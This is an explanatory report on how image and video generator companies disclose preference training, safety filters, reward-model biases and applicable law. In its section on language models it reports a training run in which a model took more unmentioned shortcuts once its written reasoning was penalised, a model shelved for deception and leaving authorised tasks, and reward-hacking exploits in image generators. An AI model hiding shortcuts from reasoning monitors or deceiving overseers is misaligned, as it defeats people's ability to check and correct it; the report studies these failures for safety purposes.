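Midjourney does equally poorly in the best-known general ranking, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored companies out of 100. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 points each, while IBM led with 95. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models produces the index. The center's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the 13 models covered, of which Midjourney V7 was the only dedicated image generator. The researchers assessed OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba on language models, so those scores don't apply to the companies'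 image and video products. Alibaba's score, for example, is for Qwen 3 and doesn't reflect its long account of how it trained Qwen-Image-2.0.

Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* lists a score of zero for the company on each of the first 30 indicators, which cover data, annotators, computing power and the stages of training. Seven of the 13 companies assessed submitted their own reports, but the Stanford team had to compile Midjourney's from public information.

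Midjourney's 2026 disclosures might earn it a few of those points. One indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data, such as crawling, licensing, human annotation or collection from its own products, and Midjourney has since disclosed its methods. Other indicators cover who supplies the human data, what instructions these people receive and what they earn, and the new documents don't include that information.

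### Facts that are missing almost everywhere

Annotators' working conditions are among the least documented parts of preference training. Stanford CRFM gives a developer a point for disclosing them only if it reports pay, the main countries where annotators live and any labour protections, or admits that it doesn't know. Black Forest Labs mentions paid contractors but not how many there are, where they work or how much they earn.

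The detailed technical reports from China explain what annotators had to judge, but generally not who they were. Alibaba described the artists who scored pictures for Qwen-Image-Bench, but their scores trained its automatic judge, not the reward models for Qwen-Image-2.0. Annotators' backgrounds matter for the product as well as for labour rights. For example, people in different countries or age groups might have preferred different faces when rating pictures for Alibaba's portrait reward.

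Companies also rarely explain how users' behaviour affects the rewards. A company that says it uses user data could mean any of several practices. It might use customers' requests as training prompts, as ByteDance did for Seedance 1.0, or collect their complaints to find faults, as Alibaba does. It might also treat each picture a customer downloads or enlarges as preferred over the ones the customer ignored. Only this last practice turns ordinary use into preference data. It would provide far more judgements than paid annotation, but people may download a picture because it is striking, without checking whether it matches the prompt.

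No company says in its legal disclosures whether it trains a reward model on such clicks. Black Forest Labs comes closest to describing its use of customer data. It says that interactions through its API may have helped improve FLUX 3 unless the customer opted out, and that it trained on text and images from these interactions. Arena is much clearer, since it published the number of votes used to train its reward model and tested how that number affected the result.

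Companies rarely publish their failed experiments. Alibaba and Arena described some of theirs, but ByteDance gave no results for the methods it rejected in favour of reward gradients. Other developers can't tell whether those methods failed for a general reason or because of poorly chosen settings, so they may have to repeat expensive tests.

Even the fullest accounts leave out measured rates of reward hacking. Alibaba didn't report how many pictures degraded when it trained on all sampling steps, and Arena didn't publish how common its two exploits were before and after the vetoes. A useful report would give the share of pictures with each known fault, using the same prompts at several points in training. If unrequested text appeared in 2% of pictures at the start, 9% after ordinary training and 3% with a veto, readers could see how much damage training did and how much of it the veto prevented.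 Companies that already have automatic detectors could produce such figures with little extra work.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Companies that explain why they withhold information usually cite a contract. Microsoft doesn't name its data suppliers because its agreements with them are confidential, but it promises to update the summary if both sides agree to publicity. Midjourney gives the same reason for not naming its suppliers or its web crawlers. The reason is odd for crawlers, because website owners need a crawler's name to block it.

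These explanations are about where the data came from. None of the legal disclosures gives a reason for leaving out the reward models, and *Seedance 2.0* doesn't explain why it has no section on training. Competition is a likely motive. Flow matching and the main preference algorithms are public, so a company's advantage may depend more on its annotations, its criteria and the weights it gives to different rewards. A rival that knew these could skip much of the work of developing them. Companies also face little pressure to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that major companies try to avoid very low rankings but have no incentive to be highly transparent.

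Developers that release their models' weights have more to gain from publishing. Outside programmers are more likely to adopt and improve a model if they know how it was trained, and their work can make it more popular at no cost to the company. A release can also lead to sales of commercial licences, which Ideogram offers for Ideogram 4. The Stanford index found that developers of open models scored above average.

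A company can release a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model. Anyone who accepts the licence can download FLUX.2-dev, but the European Open Source AI Index found neither training code nor a list of data sources for it. Users can run the model and train it further, as Arena did, without knowing which preferences Black Forest Labs had already built into it.

ByteDance, in contrast, published its fullest account in its report on a closed product, Seedance 1.0. The model led both of Artificial Analysis's video rankings in the month the report appeared, so a wish to protect a lead can't by itself explain why ByteDance later disclosed less. The company's researchers also published separate papers on methods, DanceGRPO shortly before the report and RewardDance after it. Such papers can still attract researchers and citations, while competitors have to guess which of the methods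 ByteDance used in its latest model.

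## Safety work compared with that on language models

Companies publish much more about keeping harmful pictures away from users than about training on preferences. Most of the safeguards they describe act on the training data, the customer's request or the finished picture. Few act on the reward used in preference training, although this training can change how a model draws people.

### Where companies stop harmful content

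Filtering starts before pre-training. ByteDance used classifiers to remove pornography, explicit violence, child exploitation and explicit nudity from the training videos for *Seedance 1.0*. It also removed clips with low aesthetic quality or almost no movement, so judgments about video quality shaped the model before annotators compared its outputs. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes similar filtering for nudity and a partnership with the nonprofit Internet Watch Foundation to remove known images of child sexual abuse. Users may still try to combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture, so the company adds other safeguards later.

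When people use a closed product, the company can also check each request. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks whether the request breaks a rule. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, examines the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested this system on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. Harmful pictures got past every check for 1.09% of prompts with the Sunburst version and 1.41% with the faster Flare version, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences are not statistically significant.

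The filters matter more for some subjects than for others. With Sunburst, they blocked 89.1% of the test prompts about sexual content but only 9.2% of the political ones. Most of the political prompts produced a picture that OpenAI's grader rated safe.

Safety filters can also block too much. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, for self-harm, the filters caught 99.7% of harmful videos but also blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, then out of every 100,000 requests the filters would block about 5,400 harmless ones and miss less than one harmful one. The harmless prompts in such a test probably resemble harmful ones more than ordinary requests do, so ordinary users would see fewer mistakes. OpenAI made the test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, so these figures don't show what the released model would have produced without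 the filters.

Pictures of real people need separate rules, because a harmless-looking video can still be a fake. When Sora 2 launched, users could not make videos of public figures from text, and other real people could appear only if they had opted in. OpenAI later let users upload photos of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented, according to its *Creating with Sora safely*. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* now says the product closed on April 26, 2026. For Veo, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* lists separate filter categories for celebrities and children. The system rejects requests for pictures of children unless the developer has the necessary settings or permission.

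Finally, companies mark their output as AI-generated. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and now also embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A screenshot loses the metadata, which is one reason to put a second signal in the pixels. These marks help platforms and viewers recognize artificial images, but they don't prevent anyone from making harmful ones.

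### Whether any company rewards safety

Filters on a company's servers don't work on a model that people download and run themselves, so Black Forest Labs also changes the weights. Before releasing FLUX.2, it fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress concepts needed to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It hired Cinder, an outside testing firm, to attack the models with about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts came with photographs and instructions to undress the people in them or combine the images.

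Human labellers found 77% to 98% fewer violations in the released models than in earlier versions, and less than a tenth as many as in other popular open models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs chose the tests and published only relative rates, so readers can't tell how often any model produced a forbidden picture. Cinder did not test whether someone could undo the protection by training the model further, which is the obvious attack on downloadable weights.

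This is safety training, but Black Forest Labs doesn't describe it as preference optimization. Its California disclosure lists safety mitigations and reinforcement learning as separate uses of its data.

Google comes closer to saying that it rewards safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" in a list of safety mitigations. A critic is presumably a model that judges the output. The document doesn't explain what the critic judges, or whether the feedback concerned pictures or the text the model also produces. The company's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), which covers its video model, lists only watermarks and output filters as examples of mitigation after training.

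OpenAI trained part of its image system to avoid harmful output. Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before drawing. The company trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the two modes on the same adversarial prompts:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
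|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures generated | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of these that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Harmful pictures left, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Training reduced the number of harmful pictures by more than two-thirds, but the filters caught a smaller share of those that remained, probably because they were less obvious cases. As a result, the rate of harmful pictures after filtering was almost the same with or without the training. The training would still make a large difference if the filters failed.

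None of the rewards that ByteDance, Alibaba, Kandinsky Lab and Arena describe in detail measures whether a picture is harmful. ImageReward's instructions to annotators included harmlessness in 2023, but the companies that published later recipes assigned it to other parts of the system. They may also use safety rewards that they haven't disclosed.

### Experiments with safety rewards

A reward for matching the prompt works against safety when the prompt is harmful. If a user asks for a naked person, a picture of a naked person scores higher, and training on such prompts makes the model better at drawing one. Developers can leave these prompts out, but then preference training never teaches the model how to respond to them.

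Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, kept the prompts and changed what the scorer compares the picture with. They used HPSv2, which converts texts and pictures into vectors of length 1 and measures a match by multiplying the two vectors together. To find a direction s for safety, they subtracted the average vector of some unsafe descriptions from the average of some safe ones, then scaled the result to length 1. If a prompt's vector p points away from s, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts it:

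p′ = ( p + α s ) / ‖ p + α s ‖

reward = picture · p′

where α sets the size of the shift. A two-number example shows the effect. Let the first number represent safety, so that s = (1, 0), and let an unsafe prompt be (−0.6, 0.8). A picture that matches it exactly has the same vector and would normally score 1.0, while a safer picture of the same subject, at (0.5, 0.87), would score 0.39. With α = 1, the shifted prompt is (0.45, 0.89). The unsafe picture now scores 0.45 and the safer one almost 1.0, so GRPO reinforces the safer one.

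The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way. The share of inappropriate pictures on a standard test fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and the number of nudity detections fell from 646 to 15. The model also got better at drawing what people ask for, as its GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. In most versions, the harmful training prompts were all about nudity, yet these versions also produced less of other kinds of harmful content. However, almost one picture in five was still inappropriate, far too many for a product without filters, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022.

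Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, left the generator unchanged and trained a small network to intervene while it draws. At intervals during sampling, a classifier estimates from the half-finished picture whether the result will be explicit or violent. The small network then chooses a strength a between 0 and 1 and corrects the generator's prediction:

corrected prediction = usual prediction − κ a d

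Here κ is a fixed scale and d is the part of the prediction that pushes toward harmful content. To find d, the program compares the effects of the user's prompt and a prompt describing unsafe content. If both prompts raise a value, by 0.30 and 0.20, d is the smaller number, 0.20. If one raises the value and the other lowers it, d is zero and the program leaves the value unchanged.

Training rewards the small network for lowering the classifier's score and penalizes it for strong interventions or for moving the picture far from its original course. A further reward depends on how safe and beautiful the finished picture is and how well it matches the prompt. Han and Lee report that their method beat earlier ones on ordinary and adversarial prompts. The method suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model could delete the extra network.

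The beauty term in that reward is a standard aesthetic score, and such scores carry risks of their own.

### Harms from learning taste faithfully

In reward hacking, a model earns high scores for outputs that people don't actually like. But people's tastes can also cause harm when a reward model learns them accurately, and better reward models would not fix this.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had made all the pictures, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which can't contain generation errors, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did this even when asked to judge fidelity, though the effect was larger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. The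 same people rated both the pictures and the faces, so someone who disliked a photograph's lighting may also have found the face less attractive, which could account for part of the link.

The researchers then changed 40 attributes of faces one at a time and scored 16,000 edited pictures. For four of the five preference scorers they tested, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore and only 0.30 for ImageReward. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste, which the researchers consider a plausible reason for its lower correlation.

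The correlations were weaker, between 0.07 and 0.35, for pictures that five generators made from ordinary prompts, so attractiveness accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in scores. But GRPO magnifies small, consistent differences in score within a group, so even a weak bonus for attractive faces can determine which portraits training reinforces.

When Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, the faces it generated became more attractive, but also noticeably younger and more female. In another experiment, they prompted image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure match to the prompt as well as beauty, but here raising the score produced the opposite of the request. Alibaba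 went further than these public scorers and deliberately had annotators rate attractiveness for its portrait reward.

The same taste can affect leaderboards. In a simulation based on participants' rankings, attractive AI-generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, which implies winning about 67 of every 100 comparisons. That lead is larger than the gain in text-to-image ratings that Alibaba or Arena got from preference training. But the simulation used only portraits and a very large difference in attractiveness, so the effect should be much smaller on a leaderboard with all kinds of prompts.

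In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues looked for sexualization and racial bias. They also adjusted the starting noise of three fast generators instead of the weights. Raising the PickScore this way increased the share of sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, although the prompts described everyday scenes such as holding a phone. The pictures also showed more skin. With one generator, raising the aesthetic score that Han and Lee use as part of their reward produced a similar gap between women and men.

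To study race, they started with pictures of people from different groups and used prompts that mentioned only an occupation. After optimization, their classifier labelled many people as White who had not been White at the start:

| Score that the researchers raised | Non-White people who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

These figures may be inaccurate because the classifier used CLIP and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so optimization may have caused classification errors as well as changing the people pictured. But the researchers also found bias without any optimization when they compared scores for existing pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally scored pictures of White people highest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". The scorers also tended to give higher scores to men in occupations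 where most workers are men, and to women where most are women.

Part of the problem comes from the annotations. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and racial preferences in the datasets used to train HPS and PickScore. Pre-training also contributes. Of the 5,984 pictures generated for *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 86.5% showed people with lighter skin and 74% showed younger people, but the study did not separate the effects of preference training and the original data.

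Loss of variety affects more than faces. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 20 evaluators chose the model that best provided the variety a prompt requested. For variety in tone, they chose the original FLUX model in 26.7% of cases, the version trained with DanceGRPO in 10.3% and the one trained with Flow-GRPO in 7.7%. The paper's own method did best, so a loss of this size doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of preference training.

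Most of these experiments use small public scorers and older generators. Nobody outside the companies has tested the much larger private reward models behind current products, whose biases may be weaker or stronger. Google reported that Veo 3 appeared to favour lighter skin when a prompt didn't mention race, but it gave no figures and did not identify the cause. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, its system card had a section on "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias", as the software developer Simon Willison noted. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no section on demographic bias.

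Developers can correct a known bias in the score itself. Mannering and colleagues add an adjustment that depends on a face's predicted attractiveness A:

adjusted score = score + β₀ A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ so that attractiveness predicts the adjusted score as weakly as possible while the score changes as little as possible. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Training a generator on the adjusted score would show whether the adjustment also prevents the drift toward younger, more attractive faces. The method can remove only biases that someone has thought to measure. It also needs another model to judge attractiveness, and that model may have its own biases.

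### What developers report about language models

Language-model developers also filter data and block harmful requests. They now also publish tests of how a model behaves when it pursues a task, and some results have affected releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

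Google published an unusually clear account of a faulty reward in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Generators show a similar pattern when PickScore rises while every face starts to look the same.

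Outside testers also get closer access to language models than to image and video models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Image companies have adopted some of these practices. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking by giving it questions designed for language models and having it write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. The model stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high risk, but the company kept the biological safeguards from Images 2.0 as a precaution. It had introduced those safeguards after an expert judged a few of Images 2.0's pictures accurate enough to help a novice with harmful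 tasks.

| Practice | Image and video generators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous knowledge | OpenAI had Images 2.5 write answers inside pictures; Google relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI designed the original questions for these models |
| Tests of the model's own conduct | None in OpenAI's cards for Sora 2 and Images 2.5; Google looked for self-replication and tool use in Veo 3 and found little evidence of risk | OpenAI tests for deception and unauthorized actions |
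| Effect on releases | Black Forest Labs used Cinder's results in deciding to release FLUX.2 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Reports of faulty rewards | Alibaba and Arena describe failures but not how common they were | Google gives rates for a misapplied penalty |
| Outside testers | Cinder attacked FLUX.2 with prompts for forbidden pictures; external testers did the same for Sora 2 | Four organizations work inside OpenAI |

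### How much safety work a generator needs

Image companies are arguably right to do less safety work. A stand-alone generator receives a prompt and returns a picture. It has no tools, no memory of earlier requests and no task that continues afterwards, so a test for deception would have little to measure. OpenAI similarly rules out one of the risks it tracks, AI self-improvement, because image models can't create and run code.

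Any harm such a generator does has to be in the picture, where a filter can catch it whether it came from the data, the prompt or the reward. A company can also update a filter without retraining the generator. The two modes of Images 2.0 support this argument. They generated harmful pictures at very different rates, but after filtering, harmful pictures made up almost the same share of each mode's total output. Reward hacking in images also usually produces visible faults, which customers complain about.

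This argument is weaker for models that people can download. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that users can run its open models without safeguards and that it can't fully withdraw a model after releasing it. For these models, much of the protection has to come from training.

The opposing argument starts from harms that appear only across many pictures. A picture of a young, light-skinned doctor breaks no rule, so a filter that examines one picture at a time would not block it. If a quarter of the 4 billion images made each week with OpenAI's tools showed people, a change of one percentage point in who appears would affect 10 million pictures a week. Customers might not complain, because each of them might like the picture they got.

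Image and video generators are also merging with language models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is based on Gemini 3 Flash and produces both text and pictures, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Nano Banana 2.1 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash alongside its language models. When the same network reasons and generates pictures, rewarding attractive pictures could change how it reasons. No published experiment has shown this. But Google based its assessment of severe risks from Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those tests can't show what the additional image training changed.

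Using video models to simulate the world for robots would bring another risk. Google already names robotics as a field where Veo could supply synthetic data. Annotators can see whether a cup slides smoothly across a table, but not whether it slides as far as a real cup would. A reward for convincing motion could therefore teach a video model to produce plausible but wrong physics, and a robot trained on those videos would learn the errors. This risk is also hypothetical so far. Measurements of real objects would be a better test for it than viewers' preferences.

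The evidence supports the second argument most strongly on bias and variety. That part of the argument doesn't depend on generators having goals, and it would be easy to check, because a company that compares the variety of pictures before and after preference training could also compare the people shown in them. Tests for deception would add little for a stand-alone diffusion model. If a product also reasons or uses tools, however, developers should test the finished system, including any changes from image training, rather than rely on results from a related language model.

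### Whether any law reaches the reward

Most legal duties for image and video generators concern labels, illegal content or training data. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and metadata on AI-generated pictures and videos. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A company can meet all these duties without changing its preference training.

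Chinese law comes closest to regulating the annotations. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Developers who label data must write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels for accuracy. They must also work to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics, including when they choose training data and optimize the model. A provider that discovers illegal content must correct the problem, for example through further training. Regulators can require providers to explain their annotation rules and algorithms.

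These provisions plausibly cover the people who compare pictures for a reward model. But the Measures don't mention reward models or set a test for bias in them, and the explanations go to regulators, not the public. ByteDance and Alibaba could therefore have told the authorities much more about their annotators than they published in their technical reports.

The AI Act also applies to preference training, but through confidential documentation. Besides publishing a summary of training content, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI requires it to cover training methods, key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A provider that trained a generator on a portrait reward would struggle to meet that last requirement without mentioning the reward. The Act exempts many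 models under free and open-source licences from this duty, and it doesn't require providers to show that a reward treats people of different races or ages equally.

American law requires less. California's AB 2013 requires disclosures about training data, and Black Forest Labs' is three short paragraphs long. No federal statute requires a company to explain or test the rewards it uses to train an image generator.
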